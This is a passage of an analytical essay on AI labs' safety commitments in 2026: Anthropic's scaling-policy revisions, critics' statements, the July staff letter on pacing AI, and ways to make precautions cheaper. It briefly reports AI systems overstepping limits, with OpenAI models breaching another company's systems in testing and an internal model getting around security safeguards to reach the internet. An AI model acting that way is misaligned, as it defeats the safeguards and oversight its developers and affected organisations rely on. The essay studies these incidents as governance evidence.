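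Nearly all the reasons Anthropic gave concerned competition and expense. A company would be unlikely to admit that it dropped a promise because its peers found the promise silly, but nothing else suggests that Anthropic did so. Most of the expected disapproval was of the decision to weaken the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that some people would be upset that Anthropic was moving away from hard commitments. It also pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments.

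That defence is accurate, but it also means the original promise was weaker than many people had thought. Barkett and colleagues' test for distinguishing learning from drift gives a mixed result here. The wording became more permissive and Anthropic cited competition, which suggests drift. But the company had also learned that it could not tell from its tests when to stop.

At the same time, Anthropic required itself to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a list of safety goals on which it publicly grades itself. It wrote that the goals were not hard commitments. In April, Anthropic (2026) updated the policy to clarify that it could still pause whenever it thought best, but this freedom gives rivals much less assurance than a promise to pause would.

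### Frameworks on paper and in practice

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt a practice because others expect it of them, then keep it separate from their real work, which they called decoupling. A school might have a detailed curriculum and never check what its teachers teach. A lab would be decoupling its safety framework if it published thresholds and safeguards but trained and released its models much as it would have anyway.

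The frameworks' contents give some reason for suspicion. At Seoul, the companies had also pledged to set risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below those thresholds. METR found that all twelve frameworks explained how the company would update the document, but only nine had capability thresholds. Only seven included plans to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, and without that a dangerous model can look harmless. Eight set conditions for halting development, so at most eight of the twenty companies had written that part of the pledge into a framework.

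AI Lab Watch expected labs not to follow their current policies. It thought OpenAI's security standard was too vague for anyone to tell whether the company was meeting it. It also noted that Google DeepMind repeatedly described its own measures as recommendations. It expected labs to suspect one another of cutting corners, which would weaken any promise that depends on what other labs do.

Independent reviews have mostly been harsh. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the best companies lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight. For the July 2026 edition, the institute rated nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+ and that no company earned an A in any area. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

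Of those three, only xAI was on METR's list of companies with frameworks. It had ranked fourth in the previous edition and fell to seventh when its framework was already public. Z.ai and Alibaba were not on the list and passed. Having a framework is thus a poor guide to the rest of a company's record.

These grades are only indirect evidence of decoupling. The institute relied on public data and what companies told it, so a careful but secretive lab could score badly. Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises companies that publish their weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral's low grade may reflect a disagreement about openness as much as a lack of care. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, though that doesn't make its grades wrong.

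We can test for decoupling directly by looking at what a lab did when its framework required something expensive. The clearest case is Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic built the classifiers and security controls that its policy required before release, and later wrote that the policy had led it to make faster progress. This is the company's own account, but the controls exist, and a framework purely for show would not have led to them.

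In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area, the tests had not been designed to leave the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic was apparently taking its framework seriously, since it tracked and reported a delay of only three days. But it then extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, and replaced the numerical margin with a more general requirement. It explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence.

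Both changes may have been sensible. They also illustrate how a company can close the gap between its written policy and its practice by changing the policy, which Meyer and Rowan's idea leaves out. In May 2025, Anthropic closed a possible gap by narrowing its security standard to exclude insiders, and dropping the promise to pause prevented a larger one. Someone who checked only whether Anthropic complied with its current policy would have missed these changes.

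A company can also do more than it promises in its framework. Six weeks after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, giving up sales that rivals could have taken. An auditor would therefore need to look at decisions as well as documents, and compare each version of a framework with the one before. The annual outside review in Anthropic's policy covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not how well they worked.

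### "Not a safe AI company"

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading publicly, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories argued that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, quietly weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

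The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called the signatories a rare coalition. They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the organisers cited Anthropic's February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause as an example of a weakened pledge. Heidy Khlaaf, who had questioned the evidence about Mythos Preview, had also criticised that decision. The AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes her as saying that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

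Premise 2 is about people who lose standing by seeming too cautious, but Anthropic was losing standing with many of the signatories because it didn't seem cautious enough. Other signatories were accelerationists, who want companies to build AI as fast as possible, or advocates of open-source software. They may have signed because they objected to Anthropic's lobbying or influence, and a pause would not necessarily have improved their opinion of it.

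Anthropic was being punished partly for having promised more than its rivals. The signatories acknowledged that those rivals were also racing, but singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Anthropic had the highest grade in the July index. xAI had failed, and one of its co-founders signed the statement.

Anthropic does not seem to have replied publicly to the statement. But Amodei had answered similar charges from Calvin in October, in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints. He agreed that the company had made some mistakes, and thought something would be wrong if nobody harshly criticised a company of its size. He also argued that the sacrifices it had made for safety far outweighed the items on Calvin's list. These included supporting California's law when regulation was very unpopular, putting strong biological safeguards on its models and delaying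 Mythos. He added that a company can raise the industry's standards much more effectively if it is at the frontier. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had given up a lot in these decisions, but thought other considerations had forced several of them.

The share sale went ahead despite the criticism. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it raised more than $81 billion, the most ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The statement had been public for only a day by then, so the sale is weak evidence of how much the statement may hurt Anthropic with recruits or legislators. More than 1,000 people had signed it by 24 November.

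Pressure of this kind can make a lab keep a promise, but it can also discourage other labs from making one. Suppose a strong public promise earns a lab 3 units of goodwill, and withdrawing it later would lose 10. If the lab sees a 20% chance that it will have to withdraw, the promise has an expected value of 3 − 2 = 1. At 40%, the expected value is 3 − 4 = −1, and the lab does better to promise nothing, even if everyone whose opinion matters to it admires caution.

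## The July 2026 staff statement on slowing AI development

Employees can speak out about a danger even when their company would rather not make any commitments. In September 2025, Bagiński and Buteau's *Safety researchers should take a public stance* urged lab staff to say publicly if they would prefer a ban on AGI to the current race. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, doubted that many would. Commenting on the post, he wrote that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees did so. He also worried that senior figures would come to see safety staff as radical troublemakers.

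On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement about slowing AI development. More than 1,200 had signed by the next day. The statement was much milder than what Nanda was asked about, even though the signing looks like one of Kuran's revolutions, in which people reveal an opinion they had been hiding and surprise even insiders.

### Two different requests

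Nanda made his guess in an exchange with Nate Soares of MIRI, who had co-written a book arguing for a global ban. Soares distinguished between lab staff saying AI is risky, which many already did, and saying "please shut everyone down including me". Nanda's guess of 50 was about staff who would say the latter. Soares agreed it would be hard to get more than 50 at the time, but thought even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to say.

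The signers of the July 2026 staff statement wrote that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that the world may therefore need the option to "buy time", but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

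The signers named no date for a slowdown and no condition that would trigger one. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to have one later. The tools for a pause would have to include a way to verify that every company had slowed down, since otherwise each would suspect the others of carrying on.

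Some of the press missed the distinction. ABC7 New York's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development. People who chose a mild statement because they feared sounding alarmist may therefore have gained that reputation anyway.

Nanda could still be right despite the statement's 1,134 signatures. He signed it himself, explaining that a change of pace might be needed and would take preparation, so having the option was "obviously good". This didn't require him to change his mind, since in 2025 he had already agreed with a softer statement by an OpenAI employee, who called racing to build superintelligence really bad and wished that people could coordinate not to. Another OpenAI employee had opposed any ban or pause on AI and felt good about making models more capable,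 but would "happily support a preemptive ban on dangerous ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A restriction that applies later, and only if things go badly, can attract people who would reject one that applies now.

### What the wording gained and lost

Suppose the views of 1,000 employees are spread evenly from 0 (never slow down) to 10 (stop today). A statement acceptable only to those above 9.5 would get 50 signatures, and one acceptable to everyone above 3 would get 700. A change in wording could therefore produce fourteen times as many signers without anyone changing their mind or overcoming a fear of signing.

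The milder statement is also safer to sign. In Bernheim's model of conformity, people lose esteem when their behaviour suggests extreme preferences. Someone who signs the strong statement must want at least 9.5, but those who sign the mild one want 6.5 on average, so an engineer who wants 9 can sign it without revealing to her colleagues how worried she is. Both effects would produce more signatures, and we can't tell from the total how much each contributed.

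Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* identifies three choices that widened support. The drafters asked for preparation rather than action. They wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause" or "shutdown". They also did not say how bad the worst outcomes could be, so people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the language its employees would be signing.

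Soares went through the statement clause by clause and called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He was glad it existed and liked the admission that society might need to buy time. But he objected to the opening, where the signers say that AI could bring a dramatically better future but doesn't guarantee one. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, they would close it, and wouldn't begin a joint statement by praising the commutes it might allow.

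Soares's best objection is to the phrase "address emerging risks". A signer could privately mean the end of humanity by it, while a reader took it to mean the failures companies were already having with their models. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was as ambiguous as possible, but thought the ambiguity was right because a plainer phrase would have lost signatures. Soares would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought the word "stop" would have driven many signers away.

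The disagreement reflected a real trade-off, since a vague statement attracts more signatures but each one reveals less about the signer's views. The July list doesn't show how many signers would have supported Soares's version, so an engineer who privately wants a stop still doesn't know whether she is one of 50 or one of 1,000.

### Common knowledge

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also hoped labs would start designing such mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

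Schulman did not claim that the signers had been hiding anything. A public list of names might help labs act together even if every executive had already guessed what it would show. In this it would resemble Yudkowsky's fire alarm and the poll in Andreoni and colleagues' colour game.

Nanda had considered a similar argument in 2025. He thought Bagiński and Buteau were assuming that the main obstacle to a ban was a lack of common knowledge about what safety staff at the labs thought. He disagreed, because he expected a ban to be politically infeasible even with that common knowledge. He also pointed out that many safety staff sincerely opposed a ban, so even if half of them spoke up, outsiders would just see a divided group.

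That objection is weaker against the July statement, since its signers agreed that a coordinated slowdown might become necessary. Less became common knowledge, though. Everyone could now see that senior people at rival companies held this view, but not whether any of those companies would slow down if the others did, which is what a lab in an assurance game needs to know.

### Why then, and why so many

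A week before the statement, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached another company's systems during testing. Nolan reports widespread alarm inside and outside the labs, and the breach is the most obvious reason for the statement's timing. Anthropic's announcements may also have contributed. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, after disclosing that its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its code. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, guessed that many signers were acting on "a general sense of uneasiness that a lot of things contribute to".

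The labs also had a new practical reason to want agreed rules. In the two months before the statement, the American government had suspended Anthropic's two newest models for several weeks and forced a delay in the full release of an OpenAI model. Nolan writes that it did this with few rules and little transparency. A company facing such interventions might welcome a predictable system even if it thought the danger was exaggerated.

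Signing was also much safer for employees than the public protest that the 2025 post had proposed. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signers at launch, and Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. An employee whose boss has signed has little reason to expect a reprimand, so the expected loss of reputation, r·q, was close to zero at Anthropic. Some people may have signed to please their managers. In Kuran's terms, that would be preference falsification in favour of caution, and the list would overstate private support.

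OpenAI's own history suggests that pressure of this kind was mild. In November 2023, about 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board bring back Altman. Far smaller shares signed in 2026, according to figures that Andrew Trask posted on the first evening and Mowshowitz reprinted:

| Company | Signers | Employees according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
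| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google (including DeepMind) | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. LinkedIn counts people who list a company as their employer, so it misses staff without a profile and may include some who have left. It also includes salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, whom the organisers may never have approached. If only half of OpenAI's 10,473 were technical staff, and all the signers came from that half, 6.7% of the technical staff would have signed. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so that figure must cover only part of the company, but some signers gave their employer simply as Google and may work outside that part. Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which also appears under some signers' comments, so he may have counted a few people twice.

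Even so, errors like these would have to be very large to remove a fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google. Employees of both companies had read about the same breach, so it can't explain the gap by itself. The endorsements might explain it, since Anthropic's chief executive and several of its founders signed, while the most senior Google signers that Mowshowitz names were DeepMind's chief strategy officer and its head of safety. But people who worry about AI have long preferred to work at Anthropic, so its staff would probably have signed at a higher rate even without their bosses' example. OpenAI fits the endorsement theory less well, because it endorsed the statement and helped to write it, yet the share of its staff who signed was much closer to Google's than to Anthropic's.

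A manager's disapproval may have had more effect at Meta. On the day its chief scientist signed, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described rival labs' discussion of AI as "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Trask's three counts add up to 1,095, out of between 1,134 and 1,224 names on the whole list at about that time. If he counted correctly, Meta and all the smaller companies together supplied no more than about 130 signatures. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI was conspicuously missing. These low numbers could reflect employees' fear of their boss or their agreement with him.

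The timing of the signatures does not look like public tipping, in which people sign because they can see that many others have. Of the 1,224 people who had signed by the second day, 1,134 (93%) did so before the statement came out. Only 90 signed afterward, when anyone at a frontier lab who had been waiting for others to go first could read the full list and the news coverage. Signatures may have spread quickly while the statement was circulating privately, with each well-known name making the next easier to get. But the published counts begin at 1,134, so they can't show whether the first hundred signers were harder to find than the last hundred.

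Outsiders were surprised. Mowshowitz called the list strong evidence that support was greater than people had thought, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the course of AI, became substantially more optimistic. But their surprise doesn't test Premise 3, which is about whether insiders misjudge one another. Testing it would have required asking lab employees in early July how many of their colleagues would sign the statement. The closest thing to such a forecast is Nanda's guess, made ten months earlier about a different text.

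### Doom, China and self-interest

Zuckerberg also said that tightly controlling AI would be "abandoning our values". His remark about doom is the kind of scorn we would expect one frontier lab's head to show towards other labs if premise 2 is true. But the remark is about how they talk about AI, not how they guard it, and Meta's chief scientist, its director of alignment and risk, and one of its vice presidents for AI research still signed the statement.

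Other critics doubted the signers' motives or their logic. The Next Web quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as saying "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a reasonable challenge to Amodei but unfair to most of the signers, because an engineer who stops work just gets replaced. The signers answered, in effect, that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Christian Catalini used the same reasoning against them, asking why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The signers had asked for an international effort for that reason, but they didn't explain how to get China to join it.

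A third suspicion was that the leading companies wanted rules that would keep newcomers out. The Next Web notes that critics say this about every safety letter from the big labs and that nobody has proved it. A limit on the most advanced models would be a clumsy way to exclude small rivals because it would restrict the leaders first. It could still protect the leaders if it fixed everyone's position while they were ahead, or if newcomers had to pay for the same inspections out of much smaller budgets. Self-interest is easier to suspect in the companies that endorsed the statement than in a staff researcher like OpenAI's Leo Gao, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

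A reader of Mowshowitz's post made the more practical objection that letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as the letter about Altman did, whereas this one was aimed at a government that did not want to give international bodies control over an important technology. The reader compared the signers to the physicists who opposed nuclear weapons and had little influence despite having built them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that they often don't know what matters, and that a credible public signal makes it easier for them to justify acting.

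### What labs and governments did next

White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Amodei published an essay in September urging companies to slow the improvement of their models. The July signers had avoided asking for this. Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities would help, and said that the breach and AI's growing part in its own development had convinced him. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the proposal. Amodei may also have found it easier to go further once 1,200 people had signed a milder version, but he did not give that as a reason.

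One part of his plan, Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, spread quickly. These are outside inspectors who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Within days Altman called the commitment "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. This supports premise 5 better than April's restricted releases do, because OpenAI openly said it was following Anthropic, but one rival copying one promise is still far from tipping. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by late November. Anthropic had not become more open in every respect, however. White also reports that it decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing.

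The American government mostly left the matter to the companies. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that President Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal self-regulation. The accord called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight boards, and referred only vaguely to future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was just "a start".

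The July signers had asked for an international effort, and the closest thing to one by early December seems to have been the White House's steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In a footnote to his second essay, Amodei praised the White House for those steps and for encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but they couldn't use it to verify that a lab had slowed its training. China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering and said the country had no plans to slow down.

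Two labs did slow down a little. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, which had planned to start the main training run for its next model that month, would wait until January. The company wanted the extra time, six weeks or more, to work on the model's alignment and on protecting its weights. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

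Anthropic's delay is the more interesting of the two as a precaution, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He also introduced an experimental rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. If such models came every 90 days, and each depended entirely on the one before, the wait would lengthen the cycle by about 16%. The real effect should be smaller, because researchers can keep using the older model during the wait.

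Amodei still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds unless safeguards improved. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but neither their proposal nor Amodei's was law.

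Mowshowitz (2026) doubted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example would be enough. He agreed that a leading lab can prompt its rivals to improve their practices, but argued that it also prompts them to move faster, and that even the best available practices were "woefully inadequate".

The signers had written that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone. Four months later, Anthropic slowed down alone for at least six weeks. Sinofsky was therefore partly right, since at least one of the companies could take a short pause without waiting for the government to build any tools. This doesn't refute the signers, because the loss to rivals, c, grows with the length of the delay, and a lab that can withstand a six-week delay may not be able to withstand a year-long one.

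## Ways to make going first cheaper

Anthropic could bear the burden of going first with a six-week delay. When the burden is too great for a lab or an employee, others can try to reduce it, and whatever works is evidence of what the obstacle was. Remedies can lower the effort (k), the loss to rivals (c) or the expected loss of reputation (r·q) in the rule b > k + c + r·q. If engineers speak up once they learn what share of their peers actually disapprove (q), some of them were probably keeping quiet because they had overestimated it. If nothing changes until the loss to rivals falls, the obstacle was competition.

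### Telling people what their peers think

A lab can correct q by polling its staff and publishing the result. The best evidence that this can work comes from Saudi Arabia, where only 4% of young married men had a wife working outside the home in early 2018. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average man knew 15 of the other 29. Answering anonymously, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many in their session had agreed, with a reward for correct guesses, and about three quarters guessed too low.

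Half the men, chosen at random, learned the true number for their session. Every man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. The app was chosen by 32% of the men who had learned the number and 23% of those who had not. The increase came from men who had underestimated support, whose sign-up rate rose from 21% to about 33%. Learning the number made no difference to the others.

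Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other wives. 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. Slightly more of the informed men's wives were also working outside the home, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

This is strong evidence that misjudging their peers' views can keep people from acting. A husband could sign his wife up without winning a vote. The effect was just as large among men who already favoured women's work, so the news about their peers' views probably didn't work by changing the men's own minds.

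The same experiment would be harder to interpret at a lab. Suppose the engineer gives her proposal a 30% chance of success, so that b is 3, and expects 70% of her peers to disapprove. A poll then shows that only 30% do. Her expected cost falls from 12.4 to 7.6, but she may also raise her estimate of the chance of success to 90%, which raises b to 9. She would then speak up, although neither change alone would have been enough. Her earlier silence would have been due partly to embarrassment and partly to expecting the proposal to fail.

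Bursztyn and colleagues also checked whether people answer such polls honestly. In a national survey of about 1,500 men, they gave some a list of policy positions and asked only how many each man supported. Others got the same list with one addition, letting women work outside the home. The difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share of men support the added position, without any man revealing his own answer. That share was 80%, almost the same as the 82% who agreed when asked directly. A lab could use this method to find out whether staff exaggerate their support for precautions.

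It should also ask about the drawbacks. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women's work. But it found markedly different patterns for questions about the effects on the family.

American colleges have had much less success reducing heavy drinking. Many have put up posters with messages such as "Most students have five or fewer drinks when they party". *Perception and Reality* (2003), a Harvard study, compared 37 colleges that ran such campaigns with 61 that didn't. At the colleges with campaigns, drinking didn't fall on any of seven measures, and it rose on two. But those colleges tended to have more drinking to begin with, so they may have differed in other ways too.

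Randomised trials avoid that problem, but their results conflict. In *A Multisite Randomized Trial of Social Norms Marketing Campaigns*, DeJong, Schneider and colleagues (2006) randomly chose which of 18 colleges would run campaigns. Three years later, students at the colleges with campaigns drank less and had lower estimates of how much others drank. A second trial at 14 colleges (DeJong, Schneider and colleagues, 2009) found neither effect. Its campaigns apparently failed to correct students' beliefs, so the trial can't show whether correcting them would have reduced drinking.

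Reviews of many trials have found that telling people about their peers' behaviour has little or no effect on their own. Cochrane's *Social norms interventions are not effective enough on their own* covers 70 studies with 44,958 students. After four months or more, students who had received information about their peers drank about 0.9 fewer drinks a week, from a starting point of 13.7, which the reviewers considered too little to matter. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 trials on health behaviour and found a small benefit, which disappeared after adjusting for the tendency of journals to publish successes.

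Such messages can also backfire. Campo and Cameron (2006), in *Differential Effects of Exposure to Social Norms Campaigns*, showed drinking statistics to 393 students. Most moved their estimates towards the true figure, but some students' attitudes moved the wrong way. At a lab, publishing an accurate poll could discourage supporters of the two-person rule from speaking up if they think 40% of their colleagues agree with them and the true figure is 20%.

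The Saudi men learned what people they knew approved of just before making a single choice, whereas the students read about strangers on posters and were asked to keep giving up something they enjoyed. A vote in one department is more like the Saudi sessions. But even news about approval can have very little effect. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries, who underestimated how many of their compatriots believed that people cause climate change. Learning the true figure made them at most slightly more willing to express their own opinion.

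*The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) offers a possible reason for such differences. In its mathematical model, accurate information works best where people tolerate dissent. Where dissenters face severe penalties, making it safer to speak up works better, for example through anonymity or legal protection.

### Pledges that take effect together

An engineer who knows that her colleagues agree with her may still not want to act first. A conditional pledge lets her promise now to act once enough others have made the same promise.

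In the eight-lab example, only A adopted the two-person rule when B needed two earlier adopters. Suppose each lab instead privately tells a coordinator how many other adopters it needs. The coordinator looks for the largest group in which every lab's requirement is met and finds A to G. Each of these seven labs would have six others adopting with it, which is enough even for G, the most demanding. They all adopt the rule on the same day, although no lab has changed its mind and none was willing to go second.

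*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted online in May 2026, proposes such a pledge for a work stoppage by the labs' researchers. It would work as follows:

1. A survey finds out what terms lab staff would accept.
2. Researchers sign on a secure website with their real names and proof of where they work. Each promises to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab sign.
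3. The website keeps the names secret but publishes a running count for each lab, under labels such as "Org. A".
4. Once every lab has N signers, the website publishes the names and the stoppage begins.

Signers could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. The proposal does not set values for N and K, and it suggests including seven labs, two of them Chinese.

Until the stoppage begins, signing takes a few minutes and r·q is close to zero, provided the names stay secret. Once it begins, every signer stops alongside others, and c is smaller because rival labs lose staff too. The pledge could therefore help people who would stop if others did. It helps much less in a prisoner's dilemma, where each signer would gain by going back to work while the others stayed away, and only the publication of their names would hold signers to the promise.

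Requiring every lab to take part protects signers from giving a rival an advantage, but it also gives the least willing lab a veto. If each of the seven labs had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, all seven would reach it only 21% of the time (0.8⁷).

The practical obstacles are severe. The website would have to confirm where people work without alerting their employers, and according to the proposal itself, there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address. Employers could fire anyone who walked out. Researchers on H-1B visas would then have 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor them. Staff at Chinese labs might also face trouble with the government. Secrecy would not protect anyone from these dangers once the stoppage began, and they have little to do with looking over-cautious.

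The running count would also be weak evidence of commitment. While it is far below N, people can sign without expecting to do anything, and they may withdraw as it approaches N. A researcher who replied to the proposal suggested that even a successful stoppage might achieve little, because progress may depend more on computing power than on researchers.

A lab could try the same mechanism on something smaller, where nobody would be risking a visa. In a department of 25, each engineer could secretly pledge to support the two-person rule in public if 12 others pledged too. If a department that had never discussed the rule collected 13 pledges in a day, that would be good evidence that its engineers had been waiting for one another. If it collected only two, most of them probably didn't want the rule.

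### Signing without a name

Anonymous signatures reduce r by letting people express an opinion without revealing who they are. In February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI used them in "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging both companies to join Anthropic in refusing military use of their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. The signers accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes their reasoning: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand."

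The organisers of an open letter supporting Anthropic verified every signature but let signers withhold their names. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the letter had more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google, and that roughly half the signers gave their names. Readers could therefore learn how many employees agreed without learning who all of them were.

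The share of signers who stay anonymous roughly measures how dangerous people think it is to be seen agreeing. In this case the anonymous signers probably feared their employers more than their peers, since the companies were negotiating with the Pentagon and hundreds of colleagues had signed. The same may be true of the more than 1,000 unnamed Amazon employees who warned their chief executive about the company's approach to AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). Fear of employers probably hindered the July 2026 statement on pacing AI much less, since several bosses signed it.

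Signing anonymously is safer, but it makes the signature less useful. A reader can't tell whether "anonymous, Google" runs a research team or joined last month, and an engineer who sees that 40 colleagues share her view still doesn't know which ones to talk to. Signers must also trust the organisers to keep their names secret.

Anonymity also does not affect c. In 2018, objections from employees helped persuade Google not to renew its work on Project Maven, in which the American military used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon and Microsoft took over the work. The employees changed Google's decision but did not stop the project.

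### Rules written before the emergency

Katja Grace argued that fire alarms often work through authority. In one filmed experiment she describes, people who heard an alarm mostly stayed where they were, but left quickly when someone in a warden's vest told them to go. People can obey a warden without looking afraid. The warden doesn't look afraid either, because he is following a protocol that was probably written when there was no fire.

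Grace suggested that an AI company could give one employee the job of reviewing projects for safety and the authority to set them aside. Researchers could also agree on measurable warning signs, and how to respond to them, before any model shows one. One person can make the same kind of commitment by telling colleagues that she isn't worried yet but will act if a specific thing happens.

The engineer could propose that the two-person rule take effect automatically if hired testers ever copied the weights. Colleagues who think theft is nearly impossible could readily agree, since they would expect the testers to fail. If the testers succeeded, the rule would take effect without anyone having to seem nervous by asking for it. For much the same reason, ice hockey players who would not wear a helmet alone could accept a league rule requiring everyone to wear one.

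This reduces r·q for everyone who obeys the rule. It also reduces it somewhat for whoever proposes the rule, because proposing a plan for next year makes them look less frightened than demanding action today. It doesn't reduce k or c. How people behave in a fire drill is also weak evidence of how engineers would behave, because engineers can argue with a rule for months and may have the power to change it.

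Anthropic narrowed its security standard and abandoned its promise to pause, which shows what can go wrong when a company enforces its own rules. Its ambiguous tests also show how hard it can be to tell when a rule applies. A rule written in advance therefore needs a trigger people can recognise and an enforcer who doesn't lose money by enforcing it.

Grace had another suggestion that needs no authority. She expected people to leave sooner from a hundred rooms of five than from one auditorium of 500, because five people can quickly find out that nobody will mind. A manager could apply this by having engineers discuss a proposed precaution in pairs before the department meets.

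### Agreements between rivals

A lab that adopts a precaution can reliably avoid losing ground to its rivals only if they adopt it too, either by agreement or because the law requires it.

In September 2026, the leaders of four rival labs came close to a public agreement in a single day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that at 10 a.m. Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed it an hour later. Sam Altman followed at 12:30 p.m. and Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m. No lab had copied another's precaution that quickly, but endorsing an essay is much easier than slowing down.

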